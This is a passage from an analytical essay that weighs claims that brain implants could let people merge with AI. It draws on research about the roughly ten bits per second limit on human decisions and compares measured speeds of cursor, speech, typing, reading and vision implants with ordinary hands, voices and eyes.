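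A third group of researchers puts even more weight on the instructions, because they think the delay is largely a matter of strategy. *On the importance of Task 1 and error performance measures* explains that experimenters fix in advance which task has priority. The psychologists David Meyer and David Kieras argued in 1997 that people hold back the other response to follow this instruction, and that nothing in the brain forces them to. On this view, delays should disappear once people have practised enough and can give both tasks equal priority, so the experiments with no delay are expected.

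*A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice*, a 2024 review, favours another explanation, the "memory hypothesis", which holds that people improve because they learn to load the instructions for both tasks into working memory efficiently before they begin. The review accepts that people may also make some choices in parallel, but argues that this can't explain all the findings. It also discusses evidence that part of the interference between the tasks comes from the movements themselves.

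Simultaneous interpreters listen in one language while speaking another. *Better dual-task processing in simultaneous interpreters* found that they are unusually good at double tasks, though people who are already good at them may be more likely to become interpreters. The two streams they handle are not independent, because what they say depends on what they hear. An interpreter therefore doesn't make twice as many decisions about content as a speaker does, so interpreting isn't a clear counterexample to the bottleneck.

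Even with no delay, throughput in these experiments would stay below the ceiling. Two choices, each between two keys, carry two bits, so someone who made both in 372 milliseconds would transmit 5.4 bits per second, about half the rate of a fast typist. Tasks become automatic most easily when the same signal always calls for the same response. A person directing an AI system would often have to make unfamiliar choices, which are much harder to make automatic.

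### Proposed causes

Researchers have proposed several causes of the ceiling, and Zheng and Meister find none of them sufficient. One is that neurons are noisy, so the brain must average over large numbers of them to get a reliable answer. But Zheng and Meister note that a single fibre in the optic nerve can signal the arrival of a visual feature to within a millisecond. In some experiments, one neuron deep in a monkey's cortex distinguished between two images as precisely as the monkey did.

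There is little evidence for the related idea that the brain uses up its capacity on spare copies of neurons. Many types of fruit fly neuron exist in only two copies, one on each side of the brain. In the primate retina, just one neuron of each type covers each point in the visual field, with very little overlap. A small stroke in a person's visual cortex can destroy vision in part of the visual field, which would be hard to explain if the brain kept spares.

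Another possible explanation is evolutionary. The earliest nervous systems probably steered small sea creatures towards food and away from predators. Such an animal is in one place and can move in only one direction at a time, so it doesn't need to make several decisions at once. Human thought may have inherited this one-at-a-time process and become a kind of navigation through ideas. Zheng and Meister point to memory competitors, who find it easier to remember digits by placing them along an imagined route than by memorizing them directly.

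This account makes it less surprising that people have only one train of thought at a time, but as Zheng and Meister acknowledge, it doesn't explain how the brain's wiring produces that limit. It is also a better explanation of why people can't walk in two directions at once than of why they can't follow two conversations. Zheng and Meister add that people rarely need even ten bits per second to deal with their surroundings, so human ancestors could survive at that rate. They admit this answer is close to a tautology.

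Jiang's explanation is based on timing. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but the brains' electrical rhythms kept similar frequencies. The proteins that make muscles contract also vary little between mammals, so muscles may have set a pace that brains have to keep. If so, a stream of intentions running orders of magnitude faster than the body would need a kind of timing that brains never evolved. This might limit the speed of each train of thought, but it doesn't explain why people can't have a thousand at once.

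Psychologists most often explain interference between tasks by saying that the tasks compete for a limited central resource, which combines goals, memories and sensations into decisions. Zheng and Meister object that this explains little until someone identifies the resource, and they doubt that the brain is short of neurons for making decisions. They cite a model circuit by Wang that uses only about 2,000 simulated neurons to reproduce many features of macaques' decisions in experiments. They say hundreds of these circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex, though their own figure of 100,000 neurons for half a square millimetre implies about a hundred, which is still plenty.

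They make similar comparisons for harder tasks. AlexNet, an artificial neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, uses 650,000 units, about as many as there are neurons in a few square millimetres of cortex. A fruit fly can navigate, fight and court a mate with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 flies.

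These comparisons make a simple shortage of neurons unlikely, but they may underestimate what a decision involves. Wang's circuit simulates a narrow kind of choice, whereas a person who has just read some instructions can respond to a tone by pressing a key, saying "blue" or ignoring it. Connecting any signal to any response at short notice may require many more neurons. Making tea, for example, involves 45 brief subtasks, each with its own sights and movements, and Zheng and Meister suggest that the machinery that switches between such subtasks might account for billions of neurons.

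The researchers Sebastian Musslick and Jonathan Cohen have argued that tasks interfere with each other because they share internal representations. Sharing helps people learn new tasks quickly, since they can reuse what they know, but two tasks that use the same representation at once can corrupt each other. If so, people would have to do one thing at a time because of the same sharing that makes them flexible. This could also explain some of the benefits of practice, which may gradually give a familiar task its own pathway.

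Experiments may also be too simple to reveal what the central parts of the brain can do. Researchers can often summarise the activity of a large population of neurons there with two or three variables. But the animal in such a study may only be choosing repeatedly between the same two stimuli, so its neurons have little to represent. Zheng and Meister therefore suspect that some of the apparent simplicity comes from the experiments. Experiments could have missed a richer inner stream in people, if there is one, for the same reason.

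### What an implant would have to change

Meister calls people's inability to do several things at once "a deep mystery" and thinks scientists know almost nothing about it. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineers may never find a way around the limit on conscious thought, but also that nobody really knows why it exists. Without knowing the cause, it is hard to say what engineers could do about the limit.

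The possible causes of interference between tasks have different implications for a merger. If people delay a response mainly for strategic reasons, training could help without surgery. If tasks interfere because they share representations, a device would have to give each task its own pathway inside the brain, which is much more than reading out the results. If the limit comes from a small circuit that handles one decision at a time, engineers might be able to add artificial circuits, but it would be unclear whether those circuits' decisions were the person's own. Double tasks in people whose brain halves have been surgically disconnected test what happens when two decision-making systems share a body.

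Nobody has shown whether the limit can be removed, so critics cannot rule out that some future device will raise it. But that possibility is not enough to support the merger argument, whose third premise is that a direct link would remove whatever holds people back. An implant in the motor cortex, such as Neuralink's, mainly shortens the movement stage. In the example with the tone and the letter, an implant that made the movement stage instantaneous would cut a single response from 375 milliseconds to 300, and the person would still spend 200 of those choosing.

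## What cursor and speech implants have achieved

If choosing takes people most of their time, a good implant should make someone with paralysis about as fast as a healthy person, and further improvements should then add little speed. If the body is the main limit, implant users should eventually become much faster than healthy people. These predictions are easiest to check with cursor control, because people with implants and people with a mouse can take the same test.

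Neuralink uses a game named Webgrid. One square in a grid lights up, the player moves the cursor there and clicks, and another square lights up at random. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* traces the scoring to researchers at Stanford University, who had on-screen keyboards in mind:

B = log₂(N − 1) × max(S_c − S_i, 0) / t

B is the score in bits per second, N is the number of squares, S_c and S_i are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections, and t is the time in seconds. The formula subtracts one from N because one key on a keyboard has to be "delete". It subtracts incorrect selections from correct ones because a person who types a wrong letter has to make another selection to delete it.

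The public version of Webgrid has 30 rows of 30 squares, so each net correct selection counts for log₂ 899, or 9.81 bits. A player who hits 70 squares and misses five in a minute scores 65 × 9.81 / 60, or 10.6 bits per second. If the misses were spread evenly over the other squares, the mutual information would be about 11.0 bits per second. The score therefore penalizes errors slightly too heavily, but is otherwise close to the measure used for the lamps and keys.

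### Cursor bits and letter bits

A Webgrid score of ten bits per second is not equivalent to typing at ten bits per second. Every square in Webgrid is equally likely to light up, so each selection carries the full 9.81 bits, whereas a letter of English prose carries about one bit.

A score of 11.32 bits per second on the 900-square grid takes 69 net selections a minute. If each selection typed a letter, the person would write 14 words a minute and convey only 1.15 bits per second. This somewhat understates how fast they could type, because a keyboard has fewer and larger targets, which are quicker to hit. With 36 keys, the same score would require 132 selections a minute, or 26 words a minute, but the prose would still carry only 2.2 bits per second, about a fifth of what an advanced typist conveys.

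The design of the test also affects the score. *Single-trial dynamics of motor cortex and their applications to brain-machine interfaces* describes a 36-target version for monkeys. The animal had to hold the cursor on a target for 450 milliseconds to select it, and a 200-millisecond pause followed each selection. Even a cursor that reached each target instantly could not have scored more than 7.9 bits per second. Scores from different laboratories are therefore only roughly comparable, though it is safer to compare Webgrid scores with one another.

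### From Noland Arbaugh to the 50,000-hour decoder

The best-known results before Neuralink came from *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* (Pandarinath, Nuyujukian and colleagues, 2017). The three participants reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*.

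Arbaugh had reached 4.61 bits per second by March 2024. His scores rose to about 8, then dropped to about 2 when some of the electrode threads pulled out of his brain. Neuralink (2024) reports that its engineers made the recording algorithm more sensitive to the combined activity of groups of neurons and improved how the software turned signals into movement. His scores recovered, and in July 2024 he reached 9.51 with only about 15% of his electrodes working.

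By January 2026 Neuralink had 21 participants. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that, according to the company, able-bodied people typically score 8 to 10 with a mouse and several participants had scored higher. One of them, Nick, passed 10 within his first week.

The latest record comes from a decoder that Neuralink trained on more than 50,000 hours of participants' brain recordings. Łysoń (2026), in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki*, reports that six participants set personal bests with it. Three of them beat the company's previous record of 10.39, and one, P15, reached 11.32. Neuralink also demonstrated a cursor that jumps straight to the square the user seems to be aiming for, which removes the time spent steering.

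| Player | Control | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three participants, 2017 | Implant | 3.7 |
| Noland Arbaugh, March 2024 | Implant | 4.61 |
| Typical able-bodied person | Mouse | 8 to 10 |
| Noland Arbaugh, July 2024 | Implant | 9.51 |
| P15, October 2026 | Implant | 11.32 |
| Bliss Chapman | Mouse | 17.1 |

Neuralink says P15's score is higher than most able-bodied people achieve, which fits its figure of 8 to 10 for them. But P15 is the best of a well-practiced group, so the fairest comparison is with the best mouse users. Chapman, a former Neuralink employee, scored 17.1, about 50% higher than P15, by making 100 net correct selections in a minute on a slightly larger grid.

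Arbaugh doubled his score in about four months, which brought him into the able-bodied range. Over the next 27 months, the company's record rose by only 19%, even though more people had implants and the software was much better. The number of electrodes doesn't seem to have been the main constraint either, since Arbaugh reached 9.51 with roughly 150 of them, while ElonX reports that the second participant had about 400.

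The plateau is consistent with participants spending most of the remaining time noticing the square and deciding where to aim. It could also reflect the limits of one model of implant in one part of the brain, so it may not last. But it does not support Musk's forecast of a megabit per second, which would require P15's rate to increase almost 90,000-fold.

### Handwriting, typing and speech

Implants that produce text can be compared more directly with the typist and the narrator, using the same estimates of one bit per character and five bits per word. In 2021, a paralysed man produced 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits per second, by attempting to write them by hand. In 2023, a woman with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles, reached 62 words a minute, or about 5 bits per second, by attempting to speak, but the system got nearly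 a quarter of the words wrong.

The standard formula for scoring implants would give this result a much higher score, because it treats every word in the decoder's vocabulary as equally likely. The 2023 system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words, so each correct word would count as log₂ 125,000, or about 17 bits. At 62 words a minute, all decoded correctly, the rate would be 17.5 bits per second, which is more than an ordinary conversation conveys.

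*A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Jayalath, Ballyk and Parker Jones, 2026) corrects for two causes of this exaggeration. First, people use some words far more often than others, which reduces the maximum to 9.77 bits per word when the frequencies come from British film and television subtitles. Second, the word a person wants may not be in the decoder's vocabulary. If a person is equally likely to want any of 1,000 words, a decoder with only 50 of them in its vocabulary conveys 0.28 bits per intended word, even if it always decodes those 50 correctly. A decoder with all 1,000 that is right only half the time conveys 3.98.

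By this measure, a 50-word version of the 2023 system conveyed only 6.7% of the information in everyday spoken English, even though it was 94% accurate on single words. The 125,000-word version had a much higher error rate but conveyed 72%, and a 2024 system with an equally large vocabulary conveyed 93.7%. A small vocabulary can still be useful for its intended purpose. The 50-word system conveyed 42% when measured against 36 core words for people who need help communicating.

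Jayalath and colleagues' maximum is nearly twice the five bits that a word carries in context because they ignore the surrounding words. If errors removed the same share of information from running text, the 2023 speaker's rate would fall from about 5.2 to 3.7 bits per second. The loss may have been greater, because the system used a language model to correct its output. Such models help most with predictable words, so the remaining errors were probably concentrated in the words that carried the most information.

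Recent systems make far fewer errors. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man with ALS who used a speech and cursor implant at home, without researchers present, for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He communicated 1,960,163 words at an average of 56 words a minute, or 4.7 bits per second. When researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the system got more than 99% of them right.

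At that average speed, he would have needed about 583 hours to produce all his words, or 15% of the time he spent using the implant. He averaged roughly 2,700 words a day, far fewer than most healthy people say, and kept a full-time job. The implant greatly improved his ability to communicate, but it did not make him unusually fast.

Other participants type by attempting to move their fingers. *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026) tested this with two people. One reached 110 characters a minute with a word error rate of 1.6%. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) compares that error rate to the accuracy of able-bodied typing. The other, who cannot speak, was slower, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.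 Neuralink participants have typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. The company has also reported 75 words a minute, or about 6 bits per second before accounting for errors, with a word error rate of 5.8%.

| Method | Speed | Bits per second, before errors |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting implant, 2021 | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Finger-typing implant, 2026 | 110 characters a minute | 1.8 |
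| Neuralink, imagined finger movements | 40 words a minute | 3.3 |
| Speech implant used at home, 2026 | 56 words a minute | 4.7 |
| Speech implant, 2023 | 62 words a minute | 5.2 |
| Neuralink, fastest reported text | 75 words a minute | 6.3 |
| Able-bodied typist | 120 words a minute | 10 |
| Able-bodied narrator | 160 words a minute | 13 |

Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, which it describes as a conversational speed. That would convey nearly 12 bits per second and would be a remarkable achievement for someone who had lost the ability to speak, though it would still be slightly slower than the narrator.

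### Why a slow message needs a fast recording

Angle uses the example of a police camera to explain why an implant would record 200 million bits per second when a person conveys only six or eleven. Sending a licence-plate number to the billing department takes eight bits per character, or 56 bits for a seven-character plate. But nobody could read the plate with an eight-pixel camera. The camera has to capture millions of bits because the few that matter are spread across an image that also includes the bumper and the road.

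This argument is correct, although Angle has an interest in it as the head of Paradromics, whose main selling point is the amount of data its device can record. At P15's score of 11.32 bits per second, an implant recording 200 megabits per second would collect almost 18 million bits for every bit of throughput.

Angle also argues in *AI is Not the Bottleneck in BCI* that better software cannot make up for a poor recording. He distinguishes systems limited by their decoding model from those limited by the information they receive. A better model can help the first kind, but no model can do more than guess at an intention that left no trace in the data.

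Angle cites electrodes placed inside blood vessels, which have achieved less than one bit per second in trials, enough for three or four words a minute. If such a device produced speech at 150 words a minute, a user supplying one bit per second would contribute only 0.4 of the roughly five bits that a word in context carries. AI would choose more than nine-tenths of the content. Angle compares this to picking a greeting card instead of writing a letter.

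None of this shows that people would express more if the device recorded more. Angle accepts that if human behaviour conveys less than 100 bits per second, a device with complete access to someone's thoughts could send everything they wanted to do through a 1959 telephone modem.

More data can also make an implant easier to use. The signals from individual neurons drift over time, so a decoder gradually becomes less accurate. According to Łysoń, Neuralink's participants used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating. A decoder trained on 50,000 hours of recordings learned more stable patterns, which cut recalibration to about ten minutes a week for some participants. In one experiment, a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration. Saving 45 minutes a week may matter more to a user than another bit per second on Webgrid. So far, however, combining recordings from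 different people has not improved live performance, so new users still have to train the system on their own brains.

### Two hundred bits per second from sheep

Paradromics' test with sheep and tones reached an information rate nearly 20 times Neuralink's cursor record. *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface* (Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of 201.9 and 230.1 bits per second for two sheep, nine or ten months after surgery, using signals from 421 channels.

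The rate peaked when each tone lasted about ten milliseconds, or about a hundred tones a second. At that pace, 200 bits per second is two bits per tone, enough to reliably tell four equally likely tones apart. Most of the speed therefore came from the number of tones played each second. The rate also rose with the number of channels, as one would expect when neurons are following a signal that changes so quickly.

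The experiment is a good test of hardware. *SONIC* treats the brain and the implant together as a noisy channel and controls exactly what goes in, so the researchers know how much information the implant should recover. They also measured the delay, which companies can hide by letting a decoder wait for a long block of data before it responds. The delay was 56 milliseconds, 45 of which came from collecting context for the decoder. The rate still exceeded 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. Delay matters for speech and games. Paradromics' *Think Fast* describes a Super Mario demonstration in which an added delay of 200 milliseconds made play clumsy and 500 made it impossible.

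*Think Fast* says the result is 10 to 20 times higher than Neuralink or the academic BrainGate trials have shown in humans. But the human scores include the time people took to notice a target and respond to it, while the sheep did not have to respond to anything. In one demonstration, the researchers assigned a sequence of five tones to each letter, played a text to a sheep in this code, and decoded it from the animal's brain at the speed of a skilled reader. The text was already encoded in the sound, so a microphone near the loudspeaker could also have recovered it.

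Angle himself says that data rates are very hard to compare across tasks, but the sheep tests do show that the hardware has spare capacity. Perkins and colleagues suggest using it to reduce errors and delay, or to pick up additional information such as the user's mood. These uses don't require the user to make decisions faster.

### When a decoded thought becomes a message

An advocate might hope to get around the limit with additional information of this kind, which a device could collect without waiting for the person to express anything.

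Jiang compares such a device to a "side-channel probe", a computer-security term for a tool that extracts secrets from a machine's by-products, such as its power use. Jiang wants people to confirm a decoded state before it counts as their message, partly because people are held responsible, in law and in ordinary conversation, for what they say and not for everything that crosses their minds. As devices pick up more, the limit becomes how fast people can confirm it.

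Research on inner speech shows why confirmation matters. In 2025, Erin Kunz, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford published a study in *Cell* of four people with severe paralysis who had implants in the motor cortex. When participants imagined saying sentences without trying to move, their neural activity resembled that of attempted speech but was weaker. Decoding with a vocabulary of 125,000 words got up to 74% of words right.

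The researchers also detected some inner speech that they hadn't asked participants to produce. When participants silently counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoder picked up traces of the numbers. A device that printed everything it detected would reveal some private thoughts. To prevent this, the team had participants unlock the decoder by imagining an unusual phrase, "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised more than 98% of the time. They also trained a decoder of attempted speech to ignore inner speech.

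These safeguards support Jiang's claim that decoding is not enough, but they also show that confirmation can take little effort, since someone can unlock the device once and then say many sentences. Attempting to speak already shows that the person means to communicate, so attempted speech needs no separate confirmation.

If an AI system used decoded signals to draft a 20-word sentence, the user could also approve it with a single yes. Jiang accepts that such prediction can produce real gains by reducing the number of selections a person has to make. But a careful user would have to read the sentence first, which takes five seconds at 240 words a minute. Saying it at 150 words a minute takes eight seconds, so the user would save less than half the time, and would lose that saving if the draft was wrong. Users could save much more by approving sentences without reading them, but then it would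 be doubtful whether the messages were theirs.

Researchers might eventually use inner-speech implants to test whether thought runs much faster than speech. They have not done so yet, because most of the decoded sentences were ones they had asked participants to imagine, and decoding worked much less well for open-ended thoughts. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that Neuralink's speech trial has also done what the title describes. If such systems improve, researchers could time the words that pass through someone's mind during a puzzle, instead of relying on the person's memory as Korba did.

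Scanners outside the skull are much further from this. Jayalath and colleagues estimate that a well-known system, which uses brain scans to reconstruct stories people are listening to, conveys 3.6% of the information in everyday spoken English, or about a third of a bit per word.

### Whether implants have beaten hands and voices

Some Neuralink participants now outperform a typical able-bodied mouse user on one test, Webgrid, but no implant user has matched the best mouse score. The fastest reported text output from an implant is about half the rate of a narrator's speech.

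Advocates can fairly reply that these are early devices tested on people with serious illnesses. Attempting to speak with weakened muscles is slow and tiring, and current implants cover only a small part of the brain. A healthy person with a better implant might well be faster than any participant so far. But the merger argument depends on a much larger gain, since a healthy user who reached 160 words a minute would only match the speed of a narrator without an implant.

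A stronger test would be to give skilled mouse users an implant and see whether their scores rose far above 17 bits per second once they no longer had to move a hand. For text, the test would be whether they could compose their own messages at several hundred words a minute with little help from a language model. Either result would be good evidence that the body had been limiting a much faster mind.

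## How fast people can take information in

A two-way link would also have to carry information from the machine to the person, and most of the traffic would probably go in that direction. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an implant would do little to speed up this flow. The eye already sends nearly ten million bits per second to the visual cortex, which is very good at extracting meaning from them. Sending more would not make people think or learn faster unless engineers also upgraded the parts of the brain that make sense of the signal, which means almost all of the brain. A person would therefore need what Bostrom calls a "whole brain prosthesis", but that would be an artificial general intelligence, and it could run outside the skull without any surgery.

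A device might not have to upgrade the whole brain if it could deliver information that was already partly processed. Angle suggests that between the senses and the parts of the brain that make decisions, there may be areas where a device could produce perceptions that feel rich from relatively little data. That would make the device easier to build, but it would help people take in information faster only if the slow step came before those areas, in the early processing of sights and sounds.

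### Reading and listening

Xie and Alanwar cite estimates for the ear of 8,000 to 100,000 bits per second, at most about a hundredth of Bostrom's figure for the eye. If the senses set the limit on taking in language, people should therefore read much faster than they can follow speech. If understanding sets the limit, the two speeds should be similar.

People can take in language about as fast by listening as by reading. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. The average for fiction is 260 because its words are shorter. *A Lingering Question Addressed* reports that people's reading rate is very close to the rate at which they listen most efficiently, and that comprehension stays high for speech of up to 275 words a minute. Researchers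 had long overlooked this similarity because people ordinarily speak much more slowly than they read.

Another possible explanation is that people silently pronounce words as they read, which would limit reading to the speed of speech. *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* (2023) tested this and found that the people who could articulate fastest were not the fastest readers, even though the two speeds were similar, at 422 syllables a minute for silent reading and 400 for articulation. A shared limit on understanding is therefore the more likely explanation.

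The same study is relevant to the claim that the mouth limits how fast people speak. Participants talking about familiar topics produced only 247 syllables a minute, about 60% of what their mouths could manage.

At five bits a word, 238 words a minute is about 20 bits per second. Zheng and Meister calculate a higher reading rate, 28 to 45 bits per second, from eye movements. A reader's eyes typically rest on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and take in seven to nine letters. Seven letters in 250 milliseconds is 28 letters a second, and nine in 200 is 45. That is 336 to 540 words a minute, but according to UNESCO's *Does reading speed matter?*, most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300. The calculation leaves out the time eyes spend moving and going back over earlier words, so 20 bits per second is the more realistic estimate.

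Even 20 bits per second is twice the typist's rate, partly because the typist has to reproduce every letter as well as read it. Saying each word aloud similarly slows readers to about 160 words a minute. The reading estimate also assumes that the reader takes in all the information in the text. A typist's copy shows that she took in every letter, but a silent reader can miss a name or a date without anyone noticing. The estimate of 20 bits per second is therefore an upper limit on how much an average reader understands.

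### Pushing the speed up

Speed-reading courses promise much higher rates. *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, a review of the research, found that people who read faster understand less. Zheng and Meister put a skilled speed reader at about 700 words a minute, with impaired comprehension. *Reading Speed, Comprehension and Eye Movements While Reading Japanese Novels* tested four people trained in a speed-reading method. Three had poor comprehension, but the fourth read faster than untrained people and scored nearly as well, so training may help a few people somewhat.

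Some phone apps flash one word at a time at the same spot to spare readers the eye movements of normal reading. An implant that delivered text would do much the same. UNESCO reports that the fastest reading with comprehension confirmed in a laboratory used such a display and was no more than 800 words a minute. That is about 67 bits per second, more than three times the normal rate.

People probably couldn't read a difficult report that way. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Read this blog post in less than a minute*, the psychologists Elizabeth Schotter, Randy Tran and Keith Rayner think these apps will never work for text that isn't short or easy. In their experiment, people understood sentences less well when the display masked each word after their eyes had moved past it, which made looking back useless. Eye movements take time, but they also let readers decide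 how long to spend on each word and when to check an earlier one. A device that bypassed the eyes would have to give people another way to do this, and using it would still take time.

Experiments on fast speech are directly relevant to Musk's remark about podcasts. In *Learning in double time*, Murphy, Hoover and colleagues (2021) showed students recorded lectures at different speeds and tested them immediately and a week later. Scores dropped very little at up to double speed, but fell more at higher speeds. At double speed the lecturers spoke more than 300 words a minute, according to Times Higher Education's *‘No major harm’ to learning from double-speed lecture viewing* (2022). International Business Times' *Students Still Learn From Watching Sped-Up Lecture Videos, Study Finds* reports that students who watched at 2.5 times normal speed got 22 of 40 questions right, the lowest score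 of the four groups.

Other results differ on where the decline begins. IFLScience's *Watching videos at higher speeds may save time* describes an analysis of 24 studies in which the effect on test scores grew with playback speed. But Chen, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Playback Speed and Distractions on the Comprehension of Audio*, found no harm even at 2.5 times normal speed. Lectures repeat a lot, so students can miss some words and still answer the questions, and an easy test would hide the loss.

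| Channel | Words a minute | Bits per second, at 5 bits a word | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech at a recommended pace | 160 | 13 | Comfortable |
| Silent reading of non-fiction | 238 | 20 | Normal |
| Accelerated speech | 275 | 23 | Still high |
| Lectures at double speed | Over 300 | Over 25 | Little loss on tests |
| Lectures at 2.5 times normal speed | About 400 | 33 | Studies disagree |
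| Speed reading | 700 | 58 | Impaired |
| Single words flashed in one place | Up to 800 | 67 | Adequate in the laboratory |

Musk is right that listeners can take in information faster than people usually speak. Students may even learn better when lecturers talk faster. *The effects of lecture speed and note‐taking on memory for educational material* cites an experiment with 21,835 people taking online courses, where those assigned to watch at 1.25 times normal speed were more likely to get higher grades.

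But people can follow speech at only about twice its normal speed, and phones can already play it that fast. Musk told Fridman that he listens at double speed when he is paying attention and at 1.5 times normal speed when he wants to fall asleep, which suggests that double speed takes some effort even for him. Ten times normal speed, the lowest rate he asked Fridman to imagine, would be 1,600 words a minute. That is twice the fastest confirmed reading speed, and nothing in these experiments suggests that people could follow it.

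Experiments with brief glimpses of pictures gave rates in much the same range as those for words. An advocate could still reply that people absorb a great deal through their eyes without noticing it. Zheng and Meister consider one well-studied case, in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes and the kittens' visual cortex partly reorganised. The kittens could tilt their heads, so they saw stripes within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees out of 180. Even a brain that learned this range perfectly would have gained only log₂(180/40), or about two bits.

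The kitten example shows that a visible change in the brain's wiring can reflect very little information about the world. It doesn't show how much people learn about faces, places or grammar without noticing, which could be much more. Zheng and Meister accept that people might unconsciously take in information faster than the ceiling, but they know of no convincing proposal for how.

### A word sent from brain to brain

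Reading and listening both begin with the sense organs. *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that sent 140 bits from a person in India to a person in France without using the sender's muscles or the receiver's eyes and ears. The experiment superficially resembles a small-scale version of what Musk wants.

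The sender wore electrodes on the scalp and imagined moving their hands to send a one or their feet to send a zero. A computer detected the difference and emailed the bit to Strasbourg. There, a robot held a magnetic coil against the receiver's head, over the visual cortex. At one angle, a magnetic pulse made the receiver see a flash of light, which stood for a one. When the coil was turned 90 degrees, the pulse produced no flash, which stood for a zero. The receiver wore an eye mask and earplugs and said aloud whether there had been a flash.

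The 140 bits contained at most 20 bits of information, because the researchers encoded the word "hola" in 20 bits and sent it seven times. In a second session they sent "ciao" in the same way to another receiver. The error rate was 11% in the first transmission and 4% in the second. If errors fall at random, an 11% error rate destroys about half the information in each bit, so the copies were needed. Taking the majority value among the seven copies of each bit recovered both words correctly.

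The link carried two bits a minute, so the experimenters needed 70 minutes to send the 140 bits used to deliver a four-letter greeting. An advanced typist conveys ten bits per second, which is 300 times the link's raw rate. The greeting itself contained 20 bits, so the typist is about 2,000 times as fast as the link was at delivering the message.

Most of the delay came from the equipment, which had to move the coil away from the head and back again, so the low speed does not show how fast a brain could receive signals from a better device. The receiver's experience matters more for the merger argument. Although the signal reached the visual cortex directly, the receiver was aware only of a flash or its absence, which still had to be interpreted. The researchers had also scrambled the bits, so the receiver could not have worked out the word from the flashes. The word appeared only after the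 researchers unscrambled the answers.

### Whether blind people should be told or shown

Zheng and Meister applied the low rate of understanding to the problem of restoring sight. In some forms of blindness, the light-sensitive cells of the retina die but the nerve fibres that lead to the brain survive. Engineers have tried to replace the lost cells with electrodes in the eye that receive signals from a camera. Zheng and Meister wrote that after decades of work, all the patients were still legally blind and the main companies had gone out of business, leaving people with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

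"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" proposes that a computer describe the scene aloud to a blind person, instead of sending camera images to the brain through an implant. If people extract only about ten bits per second from what they see, speech can convey all of it, including which objects and people are present and where they are. A device like this was already practical in 2018, and AI has since become much better at describing pictures.

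Their assessment of implants is now out of date. In October 2025, Frank Holz, José-Alain Sahel and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine on a trial of PRIMA, a chip two millimetres square that sits under the retina. Surgeons implanted it in 38 people who had lost their central vision to age-related macular degeneration. A camera in a pair of glasses films the scene, and the glasses project the picture onto the chip in near-infrared light. The chip's 378 pixels convert the light into small currents that stimulate surviving cells in the retina.

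A year later, the researchers could test 32 of the participants. Twenty-six had a clinically meaningful improvement in visual sharpness, and the average gain was about 25 letters, or five lines, on an eye chart. Twenty-seven said they used the device at home to read letters, numbers or words. The study had no separate control group, and some of the benefit comes from the camera magnifying text, but people who could not read with their central vision could now do some reading with the implant.

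PRIMA's success does not show that an implant is better than speech for getting information to a person. If each pixel were either on or off and the picture changed 30 times a second, the chip could receive about 11,000 bits per second, more than 800 times a narrator's rate. But a user who only wanted to know what a letter from the bank said would probably still find out sooner by having a phone read it aloud.

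The better objection to narration is that the narrator has to decide what to mention. Someone looking round a kitchen takes in few bits per second but can choose them from everything in view and change that choice several times a second. Sperling's participants had the same advantage when the tone indicated which row of letters to report, whereas a narrator would have had to pick a row before the tone sounded. A blind person can ask the computer questions, but asking takes time, and it is hard to ask about a cupboard door you don't know is open. People can therefore need a high-bandwidth channel into the eye even though they take in few bits per second.

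Angle agrees that a spoken description is probably more useful today than an implant that produces a hundred tiny flashes. But he replies that people who have lost their sight want to see again, and that no sighted person would permanently swap vision for narration. It is little comfort, he writes, to tell blind people that much of what they remember of their children's faces was subjective inflation. This seems right, and it is a good reason to build implants with many more channels. But it concerns the quality of experience, and a richer visual experience does not help anyone keep pace with a machine.

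Musk plans to enhance sight as well as restore it. In 2024 he described a Neuralink product named Blindsight, which would stimulate the visual cortex of people who have lost both eyes or the optic nerve. He expected its images to be coarse at first but eventually sharper than natural vision, with the option of seeing in infrared or by radar. Bostrom's objection applies to the added sharpness, because healthy eyes already supply more detail than people can use. Infrared and radar would provide information that eyes can't detect, but a screen can also display it.

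### Writing knowledge in

People must interpret what they receive through any of these channels. The most ambitious hope for getting information into the brain by merging with AI is that a device could skip this step and write in knowledge that the person immediately understands.

A calculation by Zheng and Meister unintentionally shows why writing information directly into the brain is an attractive idea. A person who absorbed ten bits every second for a hundred years would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or less than four gigabytes. They estimate that the brain's connections could store at most about 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. At the megabit per second that Musk forecasts, sending a lifetime's learning would take about nine hours. If the brain could receive it the way a computer copies a file, the speed of reading and listening would no longer limit how fast people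 learn.

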